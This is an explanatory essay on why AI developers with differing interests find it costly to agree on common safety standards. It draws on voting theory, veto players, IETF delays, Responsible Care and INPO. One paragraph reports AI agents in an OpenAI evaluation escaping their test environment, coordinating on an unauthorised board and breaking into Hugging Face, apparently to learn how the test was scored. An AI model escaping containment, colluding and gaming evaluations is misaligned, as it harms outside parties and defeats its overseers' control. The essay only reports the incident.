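# The costs of collective decisions in AI standards and oversight bodies whose members differ

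## Why groups with different members find it costly to decide

When several people or organisations have to act on one decision, they spend time and effort bargaining, they wait for the outcome, and some give up part of what they wanted. These are the group's decision-making costs. A member can also lose when the group decides against its interests, which economists call an external cost. Both kinds of cost arise in parliaments, farm cooperatives, treaty conferences and standards committees, and among the companies that build advanced AI systems. Several of these companies have tried to set common safety rules through clubs, pledges and plans for an industry regulator.

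For rival AI developers to adopt the same safety rule, someone has to write a proposal, the companies have to settle whose agreement it needs, and enough of them have to prefer it to the status quo, which is whatever applies if the group decides nothing. The decision rule specifies the share or combination of members who must agree, such as a majority, a supermajority such as two-thirds, or all of them. Many standards bodies work by consensus, which means general agreement without sustained opposition on important points and need not be unanimous. Even after a proposal passes, the body has to keep the companies that disliked it, and if membership is voluntary, those companies can leave or never join.

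In September 2026 the leading American AI companies had made little progress toward a shared standards body. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had discussed creating one, according to a CNN report carried by Scripps News, but Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, had reportedly advised President Trump against the idea. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, told CNN there was "no consensus" among the companies on standards.

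### How the developers differ

Heterogeneity is how far members of a group differ in interests, values, business model, capability and existing practice. The frontier developers, which are the companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability, differ in all of these. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their main models closed, with the trained parameters on servers they control. Meta and several Chinese companies have published the parameters of many of their models, known as open-weight models, so that others can run and change them. A rule that requires developers to withdraw a dangerous model after release is inconvenient for a company with closed models, but an open-weight developer cannot comply with it because nobody can recall the copies.

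A rule's effect on a company also depends on the company's position in the race. A month of compulsory testing shortens the leading company's lead by a month, while a follower may lose little. An expensive audit is harder on the follower, which has less revenue to pay for it. Nvidia, which sells chips to much of the industry, would lose sales under a rule that slowed training but would probably be little affected by a rule about testing finished models. Google both trains models and designs chips, so it has the interests of a developer and a chip designer.

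Members also disagree about how dangerous advanced AI is. A company whose leaders think an advanced model could cause a catastrophe will accept delays that seem wasteful to a company whose leaders think the danger is remote. Existing practices differ too. Many companies have a safety framework, a document stating which capabilities the developer treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. A common rule that resembles one company's framework requires little change from that company and more from the others.

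An incident in July 2026 gave all of them a reason to talk. AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The attack ran from July 11 to 13, and Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. Four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The CNN report describes the break-in as an attempt to cheat on the test, but METR found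 that the agents seemed to be after information on how the scoring program worked more than the answers. The attack harmed a company that had no part in the test, and it happened before any release, so a rule that only required longer testing before release would not have prevented it.

### Two costs, and the rule that balances them

The best-known account of how a group should weigh these costs is *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent* by the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock (1962). The chapter takes the position of a single member who must choose a decision rule before knowing which questions the group will use it to decide.

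If any one member can commit the whole group, a member choosing the decision rule expects many decisions that hurt it, because whoever makes a decision gets the benefit while the whole group shares the bill. Buchanan and Tullock give the example of a town where any resident can order repairs to his own street at the expense of all taxpayers, and the town ends up with far too much roadwork. The expected losses fall as the rule requires more members to agree, and they reach zero at unanimity, since no member will consent to its own loss.

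Decision-making costs rise as the rule requires more members to agree, and they rise most steeply near unanimity. When the rule leaves some members to spare, the others can respond to a member's exorbitant demands by seeking somebody else's agreement. Near unanimity, they have nobody else to turn to, so each member can gain by withholding consent. Buchanan and Tullock thought that requiring full unanimity in a group of any size would normally make agreement almost impossible. In a later chapter, *The Costs of Decision-Making*, however, they argued that rational parties would probably reach agreement eventually, but might spend more on bargaining than the agreement was worth.

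Their everyday example is zoning. Some American towns allow a departure from the zoning plan unless a fifth of nearby property owners protest, so four-fifths must consent, at least tacitly. That is far easier to get than everyone's consent. An owner who holds out for a large payment has to worry that he won't find enough allies to block the change and will get nothing.

The member prefers the rule with the lowest total of the two costs. In an invented example, six developers form a body, and *k* of them must agree before it acts. A member's expected external costs are 10(6 − *k*) and its expected decision-making costs are *k*², in whatever unit the member cares about.

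| Members who must agree (*k*) | External costs | Decision-making costs | Total | Total if decision-making costs rise by half | Total if external costs rise by half | Total if both rise by half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 1 | 51 | 51.5 | 76 | 76.5 |
| 2 | 40 | 4 | 44 | 46 | 64 | 66 |
| 3 | 30 | 9 | 39 | **43.5** | 54 | 58.5 |
| 4 | 20 | 16 | 36 | 44 | 46 | 54 |
| 5 | 10 | 25 | **35** | 47.5 | 40 | **52.5** |
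| 6 | 0 | 36 | 36 | 54 | **36** | 54 |

With the original costs, the best rule requires five of the six signatures, at a total cost of 35. Each further signature reduces external costs by 10. The fifth adds 9 in decision-making costs, so it is just worth requiring, but the sixth adds 11. A quadratic curve favours unanimity more than Buchanan and Tullock did, because it lacks the sudden rise in decision-making costs they expected at the end. Nothing in the calculation favours a simple majority, and Buchanan and Tullock explicitly saw nothing special about 51 per cent compared with 49.

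When members become less alike, the total cost of deciding rises in all three cases below, but the best rule depends on which costs increase. If only bargaining costs rise by half, the best rule drops from five of six to three of six, and the total rises from 35 to 43.5. If only each member's potential loss from an adverse decision rises by half, the best rule is unanimity, and the total is 36. If both costs rise by half, the best rule is still five of six, but the total is 52.5.

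Buchanan and Tullock reached much the same view in words. They expected people to bargain harder with strangers, because each is less sure what the others want and how well they bargain, and they expected people in a divided community to fear its decisions more. Near-unanimity is too costly for such a community, but its members will not accept anything less. Buchanan and Tullock therefore advised deciding fewer things collectively. The table can illustrate this if we add a cost to each member of having no common rule, say 45. With the original costs, any rule that requires the agreement of two or more members improves on that. When only bargaining costs rise, only rules requiring three or four of the six members do. When both costs rise, no decision rule gets below 45, and the body is not worth forming. This conclusion depends on the figure of 45, and an incident such as the one at Hugging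 Face is a reason to think that the cost of having no common rule for AI has risen.

Two assumptions of the model fit AI developers badly. The first is that members cannot foresee which side of future votes they will be on, so they choose a voting rule more or less impartially. Buchanan and Tullock admitted that their analysis had little to offer where a sharp and lasting division gives one coalition a clear advantage from the start. An open-weight developer in a body of closed-model companies can already see that it would be outnumbered on any question about publishing parameters, and it will bargain over the voting rule with that in mind. The second assumption is that members stay. Buchanan and Tullock noted that where people can move to another town, the cost of moving limits how much an adverse decision can harm them and how much effort bargaining is worth. But a household that moves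 away takes its affairs with it, whereas a developer that quits a safety body goes on releasing models into the same world as the companies it left.

### What firms with many owners look like

Business firms offer a check on this reasoning because there are many of them and competition weeds out arrangements that work badly. In *The Ownership of Enterprise* (1996), Henry Hansmann, a legal scholar at Yale, asked why investors own most large firms while customers, suppliers or workers own others. According to Orts's review of the book, Hansmann answers by comparing the costs of dealing with a firm by contract with the costs of owning it, which include the difficulty of deciding together.

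Hansmann (2006), in *Ownership and Organizational Form*, divided the costs of collective decisions among owners into two kinds. The first comes from the process of deciding, which includes informing the owners, discussing the matter, and forming and breaking coalitions. The second comes from poor decisions, for instance when a majority vote follows the median owner although the average of the owners' interests lies elsewhere, or when those who control the agenda skew the result. He argued that both costs grow as the owners' interests diverge.

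He found that two or three owners can differ a good deal and still run a firm by negotiating, as when one partner puts up the money and the other manages the business. When a firm has more owners than that, their stakes are usually very similar. Farm marketing cooperatives typically handle a single crop, such as wheat or cranberries, although a mixture would spread risk and save on overheads. Drivers may own a bus company, or senior lawyers a law firm, but drivers rarely share ownership with mechanics, or lawyers with clerks. Hansmann (1998) similarly wrote in *Employee Ownership Of Firms* that worker ownership does relatively well where control rests with employees who have "highly homogeneous interests".

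Owners also accept weaker incentives to avoid arguments. Leading law firms used to divide profits among partners strictly by age, which removed any financial reward for working harder. Hansmann thinks they did this to prevent quarrels over who deserved what. Other scholars see the practice as a way for partners to insure one another, but Hansmann replies that people in other trades, especially family farmers, bear enormous risks without such arrangements.

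His remarks on franchises are most relevant to industry self-regulation. Hardware shops and grocers often jointly own the company that supplies them and licenses their brand, but fast-food restaurants rarely do. A dirty restaurant harms every other restaurant in its chain, so the company that runs the chain must be ready to expel offenders, and co-owners who regard one another as equals seem unable to do this strictly. A safety body that AI developers owned and ran themselves would have the same difficulty punishing a member.

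Hansmann concedes that nobody seems to have systematically measured how quickly shared ownership becomes rarer as the number of owners grows, and that he cannot say whether most of the cost comes from the decision process or from poor decisions. A standards body also differs from a firm in that it has no profits to divide, and market competition won't close it if it works badly. If the comparison holds at all, it suggests that a body made up of different kinds of developers will tend to stick to subjects on which their interests coincide, much as a farm cooperative may handle only one crop, such as cranberries.

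### Veto players and a rule on testing

Buchanan and Tullock focused on how many people must agree to a decision, whereas the political scientist George Tsebelis focused on which particular actors must agree. His *Veto Players* (2002) defines a veto player as an individual or collective actor who has to agree before the status quo can change. A president with the power to refuse a bill is one, and so is each party in a coalition government. The winset of the status quo is the set of proposals that all veto players prefer to it. This set shrinks as veto players become more numerous or their preferences diverge, and when it is small, large changes are impossible. Tsebelis declined to call this good or bad, and people who like the status quo will welcome veto players.

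Five developers, for example, are negotiating over how many weeks of outside testing a new model must go through before release. They prefer 2, 4, 6, 8 and 12 weeks. No rule exists, and competition keeps any of them from testing while the others ship, so the status quo is 0. Each accepts any rule closer to its preferred length than 0 is. The developer that wants 2 weeks accepts anything below 4, since 4 is as far from 2 as 0 is. The others accept anything below 8, 12, 16 and 24 weeks respectively.

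Under unanimity, then, only rules below 4 weeks can pass. If four of the five votes are enough, the group can outvote the most reluctant developer and adopt any rule below 8 weeks. If three are enough, the limit is 12 weeks. Under majority voting, 6 weeks also beats every alternative in a head-to-head vote, because the developers that want 6, 8 and 12 weeks prefer it to anything shorter, and those that want 2, 4 and 6 weeks prefer it to anything longer.

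That result depends on there being a single question. Tsebelis points out that with two or more questions, there is rarely a proposal that beats all others. If the developers vote on both testing time and how much of the results to publish, then for almost any package, some majority will prefer a different one.

The agreement also depends on who drafts the proposal. If the group needs unanimity and can only accept or reject the proposal, a drafter that wants 12 weeks will propose slightly less than 4, and a drafter that wants 2 weeks will propose 2. With the same members and the same rule, one agreement is almost twice as strict as the other.

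Suppose that a sixth developer joins and wants only half a week. It rejects anything of 1 week or more, so the range that all members accept shrinks from below 4 weeks to below 1. A newcomer that wanted 5 weeks would have changed nothing, because it would accept everything the 2-week developer accepts. In *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, Tsebelis (2000) calls this absorption, meaning that a veto player whose position lies between those of the others adds no obstacle. A large body whose members think alike may therefore find it easier to act than a small one with a single outlier. The half-week developer would also be much less of an obstacle if any four of the six could approve a proposal, since everything below 8 weeks could still pass.

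Until the 1980s, the European Union's governments in practice decided unanimously. The Single European Act, which came into force in 1987, introduced qualified majority voting, and in Tsebelis's account hundreds of pieces of legislation and a completed single market followed within five years. Much else was changing in Europe at the time, but the increase in legislation is consistent with his theory.

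The outcome depends on the status quo. Suppose the five original developers are already bound by a 4-week rule. The developer that wants 2 weeks would like to shorten it, the one that wants 4 is content, and the other three would like to lengthen it. No change can win unanimous support, so under unanimity the rule stays at 4 weeks, and the developer that would never have agreed to it remains bound by it. A majority could still move the rule to any figure between 4 and 8 weeks.

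### The law of the least ambitious program

In 1980 the Norwegian political scientist Arild Underdal drew a general lesson from negotiations over fisheries in the North-East Atlantic. When joint management requires the agreement of every significant party, and the parties judge it only on its own merits, they will get no further than measures "acceptable to the least enthusiastic party". *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program* (Hovi and Sprinz, 2006) quotes this wording and examines how far the law applies. An agreement that fits the law is a lowest-common-denominator outcome, no stricter than the least willing necessary member accepts. In the testing example, any agreement below 4 weeks is such an outcome.

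Underdal's law applies widely. Hovi and Sprinz cite a database of international environmental regimes in which the formal rule was unanimity or consensus in 47 per cent of cases, but members followed one of these two rules in practice in 79 per cent. Groups that could outvote a member evidently often prefer not to. Underdal later added that only pivotal parties, those an agreement cannot do without, have a veto in practice. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, for example, came into force although the United States had repudiated it.

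Hovi and Sprinz's main objection, which the 4-week status quo illustrates, is that Underdal had in mind parties with no existing agreement, each of which goes its own way if talks fail. Where a common rule already exists and stays in force when talks fail, a unanimity requirement protects it, however strict it is. Even a two-thirds requirement can have this effect. Under the convention on trade in endangered species, members need two-thirds of the votes to ban trade in a species and two-thirds to lift the ban, so a little over one-third can keep a ban in place indefinitely. This protection is weaker in voluntary bodies, because a member that cannot repeal a rule can still leave.

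The law can also fail because of the order of voting. Suppose one developer wants 2 weeks of testing and another wants 3, and both prefer either figure to none. If they vote on 3 weeks first, the less ambitious developer vetoes it, knowing that the other will then settle for 2. But if they vote on 2 weeks first, the more ambitious developer can get 3 by vetoing that proposal.

Negotiators who want more than the least willing party would freely accept have several ways to get it, most of which relax one of Underdal's two conditions. Side payments relax the condition that parties judge a measure only on its own merits. If each week between a rule and a developer's wish counts as a loss of 1, a move from 0 to 6 weeks leaves the 2-week developer worse off by 2 and the other four better off by 20 in total, so they could compensate it ten times over. But as Buchanan and Tullock described, anyone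 who expects to gain from a bargain has reason to hide how much it wants the deal. Once payments are on offer, the 2-week developer will say that it can hardly accept 1 week, and the 4-week developer may claim to have doubts too.

Payments to secure agreement need not go to the most reluctant party. In the 1980s, European governments negotiated limits on emissions from large power plants under a unanimity rule, and Britain was the main opponent. Hovi and Sprinz recount that other governments compensated Britain's allies until Britain was the only opponent left, and it then gave way.

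Members can compensate each other without cash by linking issues. The developer that prefers 2 weeks of testing may care little about the length but a great deal about whether tests by its own staff count, so it can concede on length in exchange for having those tests count. However, each added issue gives members more to bargain over and removes the stable majority that a single question provides.

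Parties can also set different duties for different members. Environmental and trade treaties give poorer countries weaker obligations, later deadlines, or help with money and technology. For AI developers, the equivalent might be a 6-week requirement for the largest companies and a 2-week one for small ones. But somebody has to set the size threshold, and companies just above it will dispute where it falls. Hansmann's law partners shared profits by age to avoid such arguments, so a flat rule that suits nobody perfectly may be easier to agree on than a fair one.

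Unanimity is easier to reach in a smaller club because fewer members must agree. *Toward Effective International Cooperation on Climate Change* (Victor, 2006) recommended limiting the key climate agreements to the countries that matter most. If the testing club leaves out the 2-week developer, the range that all its members accept doubles to anything below 8 weeks. But the excluded company goes on releasing untested models, perhaps to the club's former customers, so this remedy suits cases where the outsider's participation isn't essential. Clubs can try to grow by paying newcomers to join, an approach that Sælen's *Side-payments* explored for climate policy with numerical simulations. A larger body can also use a different voting rule. Any one of four companies can block a decision that requires unanimity, but no single member can block a body of six that needs any four votes, so by Buchanan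 and Tullock's reasoning the larger body should find it easier to decide.

### Values, facts and who pays

A company may want 2 weeks of testing for different reasons. It may accept that longer tests would catch more dangers but think that earlier benefits to medicine or the economy are worth the risk. It may believe that testers will find everything they are going to find in the first ten days. Or it may agree that 6 weeks would be better for everyone but object to paying most of the cost. A spatial model represents all three positions as the number 2, even though they call for different remedies.

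Disagreements about facts are the most likely to be resolved. Buchanan and Tullock distinguished differences of opinion about how a rule will work from conflicts of interest, and thought that analysis and discussion could reduce the differences of opinion. The developers could run 6-week tests on a few models and count what they found after the second week, or adopt a provisional figure with a date for review. An outside investigation such as METR's also helps, because companies that disagree about the danger can at least argue from the same account of what happened.

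If members disagree about who pays, more evidence won't help, because nobody disputes the facts. Compensation, a common fund for testing, or lighter duties for smaller companies may settle the disagreement.

Disagreements about values are harder to settle than disagreements about facts. Two companies can agree on the odds of a disaster and the cost of preventing it, and still differ over whether to take the risk. Their remaining options are to vote under a rule that the losers accepted beforehand, form clubs of like-minded members, leave the subject alone, or let a public authority decide. Buchanan and Tullock leaned towards leaving such subjects alone in communities without a basic consensus on values. That advice is uncomfortable for catastrophic risk, because their model counts only the costs to members, and most of the people a dangerous AI model could harm don't belong to any developers'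 club.

The three are hard to tell apart in practice, because a company that doesn't want to pay has an incentive to present its objection as doubt about the evidence. One test is to offer to cover the company's costs and see whether it still doubts the evidence. Johnson's remark that the companies have no consensus is consistent with any of the three, as is Zuckerberg's reported advice to the President. Whoever tries to bring the companies together will have to find out which it is before choosing between a joint research programme, a fund and a vote.

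## What internet, chemical and nuclear industry bodies show

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes standards that let computers exchange data, including protocols for routing packets and assigning network addresses. When it began in 1986, most participants were academic and government researchers, but companies with products to sell joined in large numbers in the 1990s. Because the IETF keeps its drafts and committee emails in public archives, economists can estimate how much the newcomers slowed its work. The American chemical industry and the operators of American nuclear plants set up bodies closer to what AI developers have discussed, since their purpose was safety. Their harder task was getting members to do what they had agreed to.

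### Rough consensus

The IETF has no members, and anyone can take part. A working group forms around a problem, and participants post proposals called Internet Drafts, which they discuss by email and at three meetings a year. When the chair judges that the working group has reached "rough consensus" on a draft, a steering group of about twenty people reviews it and asks the whole IETF for comments. If the steering group is satisfied, the IETF publishes the draft as a Request for Comments, or RFC.

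*On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) explains that the chair must judge whether participants have addressed every serious technical objection. They must consider and answer each one, but they need not change the draft to accommodate it. If five people warn that a protocol will congest the network and nobody replies, there is no rough consensus, even if a hundred others want to go ahead. If an engineer prefers a more elegant algorithm, hears why the group wants a proven one, and then recruits a hundred colleagues to write in support, the chair can overrule them all. To discourage people from treating decisions as votes, chairs sometimes ask a room to hum for or against a proposal, and use the result to decide where to start the discussion.

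Under this rule, a single stubborn participant cannot veto a proposal, since the chair can declare consensus despite the objection. This gives the chair considerable power, though objectors can appeal. Resnick also condemned "horse-trading", in which two people drop their objections to each other's proposals, because both technical problems then remain in the finished standard. So the IETF officially does not link issues to reach agreement.

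Nottingham and Resnick (2026), in *Making Decisions in IETF Working Groups*, warned that someone who objects merely to cause delay can still stall a group indefinitely. They advised chairs not to guess at motives, and to set an objection aside if the person who raised it cannot explain it or will not engage with the answers. Their text would let a chair call for consensus again after a failed attempt, but not establish it "by attrition" while the same objections stand unanswered. It is a draft they submitted as individuals, not IETF policy.

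### How much companies slowed the standards

Simcoe's *Standard Setting Committees* (2010), a manuscript that became a 2012 article in the *American Economic Review*, tracks 2,601 drafts that IETF working groups received between 1993 and 2003 and revised at least once. The drafts that became standards took an average of 774 days from first submission to final revision, and that time grew by about 49 days a year. Meanwhile, the private sector's share of IETF participants rose from roughly half in 1993 to more than 80 per cent in 2001.

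Standards could have slowed down for other reasons, such as harder technology or overworked reviewers. To account for this, Simcoe compared them with RFCs that the IETF publishes as informational or experimental. These go through the same review, often in the same working group, but carry no endorsement, so a company loses little if a rival's idea appears in one. They took 595 days on average. If a group with many company engineers is slow only with its standards, a slow chair or a difficult subject is unlikely to be the reason.

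To measure commercial interest, Simcoe took the email domains on each group's mailing list over the preceding year and calculated what percentage belonged to companies. He called this the "suit-to-beard" ratio. In his main estimate, each additional percentage point widened the gap between standards and other documents by 7.8 days. Company participation in working groups grew by about 30 points over the period, which corresponds to a widening of 234 days, or almost eight months.

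The estimate varies with the method. The right-hand column below gives the sum of his coefficients, which shows how much longer the standards themselves took, before subtracting the trend in the other documents.

| Method | Widening of the gap, in days per percentage point | Added time for standards alone, in days per percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| All published documents | 7.8 | 4.5 |
| Only documents with similar characteristics | 6.8 | 5.5 |
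| Comparison within the same working group | 5.4 | 6.1 |
| Correction for drafts that switched type | 12.3 | 5.9 |
| Standards only | not applicable | 4.2 |

The columns differ because informational and experimental documents moved slightly faster in the more commercial groups under most methods. Simcoe's estimate of eight months assumes that standards would have sped up too if nobody had fought over them. Without that assumption, 30 points come to between four and six months, as the right-hand column shows. Either figure is long in a business where products can be out of date within a year or two.

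As the theory predicts, the delays were also longest in standards for applications and data transport, where companies were bringing out new products. Microsoft and AOL, for example, brought rival proposals to a group on instant messaging while they were fighting over the same market. Delays were small or absent in routing, where the main protocols were already settled. Standards with an academic or non-profit author took about five months longer than others, relative to the comparison documents. Simcoe suggests that such authors have less to trade, because they usually work on one or two standards and cannot offer a company a favour on another. That would mean some bargaining of the kind Resnick disapproves of does go on, and saves time. The evidence for this is weaker, because the difference shrinks to about three months and is no longer statistically significant when Simcoe compares documents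 within the same group.

Companies were not randomly assigned to working groups, so the study cannot prove that conflict caused the delay. A company email address is only a rough sign that its user has something to lose. Simcoe's other measure, the patents held by companies with proposals before a group, had no clear effect on the gap. Authors can also move a controversial standard onto the informational track, and one such proposal went through 48 revisions as a standard before the IETF published it as informational. Simcoe tried to correct for this by using the wording of each first draft, which usually shows what its authors intended, and got a larger estimate of 12.3 days. He did not measure whether the slower standards were better, or how much the wait harmed internet users.

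Differences in what members stand to gain from a decision delay it. The companies in the slowest groups were not especially varied, and a group made up entirely of equipment makers took longer than one that also included professors. Two equipment makers with competing designs cannot both have their own design become the standard, whereas cranberry growers who share a cooperative all gain from a higher cranberry price. AI companies with closed models and similar safety frameworks can also differ a great deal in what they stand to gain.

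### The war of attrition

*Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2009; published in the *RAND Journal of Economics* in 2012) models a contest between two companies with competing proposals, where neither can pay the other and a compromise is impractical. Each company knows the quality, *q*, of its own proposal but not of its rival's, and both would rather have either proposal than no standard. The contest ends when one gives in.

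If the winning proposal has quality *q*, the company sponsoring it gets *Wq* and the losing company gets *Lq*. *W* is larger than *L* because the winner may own patents on the technology or have a product nearly ready. Farrell and Simcoe define vested interest as *v* = (*W* − *L*)/*L*, so *v* is 1 when the winner's payoff is twice the loser's. If *v* were zero, both companies would want the better proposal to win and could agree by talking.

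A company that holds out for another week delays whatever it would get by conceding, but its rival might give in that week. The payoff from conceding depends on the quality of the rival's proposal, while the payoff from winning depends on the quality of the company's own proposal, so a company with a good proposal has more reason to wait. In the symmetric equilibrium, where both companies follow the same strategy, the one with the worse proposal always gives in first, so the group gets the better standard after a delay.

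The time at which a company with quality *q* gives in is

*t*(*q*) = (*v*/*r*) × [log *μ* − log *K*(*q*)]

where *r* is the rate at which companies discount later gains, *μ* is the average quality of proposals, and *K*(*q*) is the part of that average contributed by proposals at least as good as *q*. Suppose that quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The formula then becomes *t*(*q*) = −(*v*/*r*) log(1 − *q*²). With *v* = 1 and a discount rate of 50 per cent a year, which suits a fast-moving market, a company with a proposal of 0.4 gives in after about four months. One with a proposal of 0.8 holds out for two years. A contest between 0.8 and 0.9 therefore takes two years to settle a choice that hardly matters, and even the winner might have preferred a quick coin toss.

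Farrell and Simcoe asked when a neutral party should step in if it cannot tell which proposal is better but can wait and then choose at random. Waiting removes the worst proposals, since their sponsors give in early. After that, the remaining companies concede too slowly for the improvement in quality to be worth the delay. In the example with *v* = 1, the best time to choose is after just under three months, when any company with a proposal of quality below one-third has conceded.

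The next table gives the example's results for three levels of vested interest. Each figure is the companies' combined expected gain as a percentage of what they would gain if they could pick the better proposal immediately.

| Winner's share compared with the loser's | Hold out until one side concedes | Toss a coin at once | Wait until the best moment, then toss a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 88 | 75 | 90 |
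| 2 times | 80 | 75 | 86 |
| 3 times | 69 | 75 | 82 |

When the winner gets three times as much as the loser, an immediate coin toss beats holding out, and a short wait followed by a toss does better than either. A higher discount rate would not change these percentages, because companies would concede sooner but lose more from each month of waiting.

Few standards bodies would toss a coin openly, and Farrell and Simcoe note that a known lottery might encourage companies to submit weak proposals. A government deadline or a large customer can also settle the contest, as can neutral committee members if the voting rule lets them decide. The International Organization for Standardization can approve a draft with two-thirds of its participating members after trying to resolve negative votes. OASIS, a software standards consortium, requires two-thirds in favour and no more than a quarter against.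 Such rules save time because a group can adopt one proposal while the sponsor of its rival still objects, but the group risks adopting the worse one. An IETF chair, unlike the neutral party in the model, is supposed to understand the arguments, and can sometimes end the contest without that risk. Resnick mentions groups that flipped a coin, but only to choose which proposal to discuss first.

Another remedy is to reduce what the winner gains, for instance by limiting what it can charge for patents in the standard. This shortens the delay without making the choice worse.

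The model also has a bias that matters for AI. In the model, willingness to wait is a sign of quality, but a large company may just need a standard less urgently than a small one. The problem is worse with safety rules, because a developer may prefer to have no rule. It then loses nothing by waiting and can outlast a rival with a much better proposal. In that case, a deadline helps only if missing it leads to something the developer dislikes.

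### A dispute over AI at the IETF

The IETF chartered a working group on AI, the AI Preferences group, in January 2025 to make it easier to express how AI models should use content from the internet, according to its *Progress on AI Preferences* (2025). The group was to send its specifications to the steering group by August 2025. In September 2025, an official moved the deadline to August 2026, according to the group's history in the IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)*.

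Much of the trouble was over vocabulary. A website owner who wants to allow some uses by AI and refuse others needs categories that everyone understands the same way. Open Future (2026), a European digital commons organisation, recounted that participants left a meeting in London thinking they were close to consensus, although they had rushed the discussion of how AI systems use content after training. Participants could not reconcile two positions on a broad category for such uses, and the editors kept the category in the draft under a new name. A final call for consensus then failed. The IETF's *Session Summary* (2025), the unofficial record of a November 2025 meeting, describes the group as "back to square one".

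Minutes from the IETF (2026) show that by the March 2026 meeting the group had removed many of the contentious terms from the vocabulary. Participants also heard that work advanced at special meetings but hardly at all between them. By then the group had spent more than a year on a standard that only expresses preferences, and had given up some of the standard's content. The group would have had more to disagree about if it had been writing a rule that obliged AI companies to respect those preferences.

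### Responsible Care and the firms that joined it

A company that loses an argument at the IETF usually adopts the standard anyway, because its products have to work with everyone else's. Companies don't have this incentive to follow a pollution or safety rule. A firm that agrees to one and quietly ignores it saves money, and customers may never notice.

The American chemical industry adopted its Responsible Care programme at the end of the 1980s. In 1984, a gas leak from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of chemical companies everywhere. The Chemical Manufacturers Association made participation a condition of membership. Members accepted a set of principles and six codes of practice, on subjects such as preventing pollution, running plants safely and talking to local residents. The codes covered how firms should manage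 these matters but set no common limits on emissions, which made them easier for very different firms to sign. For years members assessed their own progress, and the association did not expel anyone for falling short.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), the management scholars Andrew King and Michael Lenox examined whether the programme had worked. They used data from 1987 to 1996 from the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register of the chemicals that American plants release. The data covered some 3,600 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms, of which roughly 130 took part in Responsible Care. King and Lenox weighted each plant's releases by toxicity and compared them with the releases expected from a plant of its size in the same line of business, to see whether members improved faster than other firms.

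The industry as a whole was becoming cleaner, but King and Lenox found no sign that membership sped this up. In some of their estimates, members improved more slowly than non-members. Members also tended to pollute more than their sector's average to begin with.

Economists call this pattern adverse selection. A firm with a poor reputation has the most to gain from a badge of good conduct, and if nobody checks, it can get one with little effort. A clean firm has less to gain and may not want to be associated with the others. As more polluters join, outsiders can infer less from the badge, which gives clean firms even less reason to belong. A body that admits everyone to avoid a quarrel over standards can therefore end up with the members that most need supervision and are least willing to accept it. In *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection* (2003), Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared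 four trade association programmes and concluded that a credible threat of expulsion could help to prevent this.

King and Lenox's comparison would miss any benefit that spread to the whole industry, for example if non-members copied the codes. It also relies on figures the plants reported themselves. But Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger, using a different method, also reached an unfavourable result in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013). After adjusting statistically for the kinds of firm that join, they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 per cent compared with similar non-member plants.

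The same two economists found a much better result for accidents. In *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents*, also from 2013, they estimated that the programme prevented about three accidents a year per hundred plants. An explosion destroys the firm's equipment and can hurt its workers, whereas neighbours bear most of the harm from routine emissions. Firms evidently made more use of the codes where doing so protected the firm itself.

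The association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, began to require certification by outside auditors in 2005. In *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019), Martina Vidovic, Michael Delgado and Neha Khanna found no clear reduction in pollution from this requirement. One plausible reason is that the auditors certified that a firm had a system for managing its environmental performance, and a firm can have all the required procedures without polluting less. An AI developer could likewise pass an audit of whether it has a safety framework and follows the steps in it, even if the framework permits nearly everything the company wants to do.

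### Inspectors from the plant next door

American nuclear operators went much further. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later that year. Every company that operated a commercial reactor joined. The title of Joseph Rees's 1994 book about INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*, describes how the utilities saw their position after the accident. Another meltdown anywhere could turn the public against nuclear power and close every plant in the country, so each utility depended on the competence of even the least competent operator.

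INPO sends teams to inspect each plant, usually every couple of years. The teams include experienced staff from other utilities, who know what a well-run control room looks like and are hard to fool. They spend about two weeks at the plant, report its weaknesses to the management and grade it from 1 (the best) to 5. INPO keeps the grades from the public, but Rees describes how it showed them to the chief executives at their annual meeting, so an executive whose plant had done badly knew that the people whose opinion he cared about most had seen its grade.

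Embarrassment did not always work. INPO had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little result. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses reactors, ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then took his criticism to the utility's board, and the company's top executives left. Rees regarded the regulator's power as essential to INPO's influence. A utility that ignored its peers knew it might have to deal with an agency that could close its plant.

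Insurance also gave the utilities a financial reason to cooperate. They jointly own an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which requires INPO membership and considers INPO's evaluations when setting premiums. Hansmann's co-owners have difficulty punishing one another, but INPO's members mostly avoided this problem because the insurer could charge more and the regulator could order a shutdown.

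After INPO's founding, American reactors broke down less often and produced far more electricity. They ran at under 60 per cent of capacity in 1980 and at around 90 per cent by the early 2000s. It is impossible to say how much of this INPO achieved. King and Lenox could compare members with non-members, but every reactor operator belonged to INPO. The regulator also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. The inspections did not catch everything. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten almost all the way through the steel lid of the reactor vessel.

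The public cannot check the grades either. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the regulator could withhold reports that INPO had given it voluntarily. Secrecy made utilities more willing to admit mistakes to one another, but residents near a badly graded plant had no right to know its grade.

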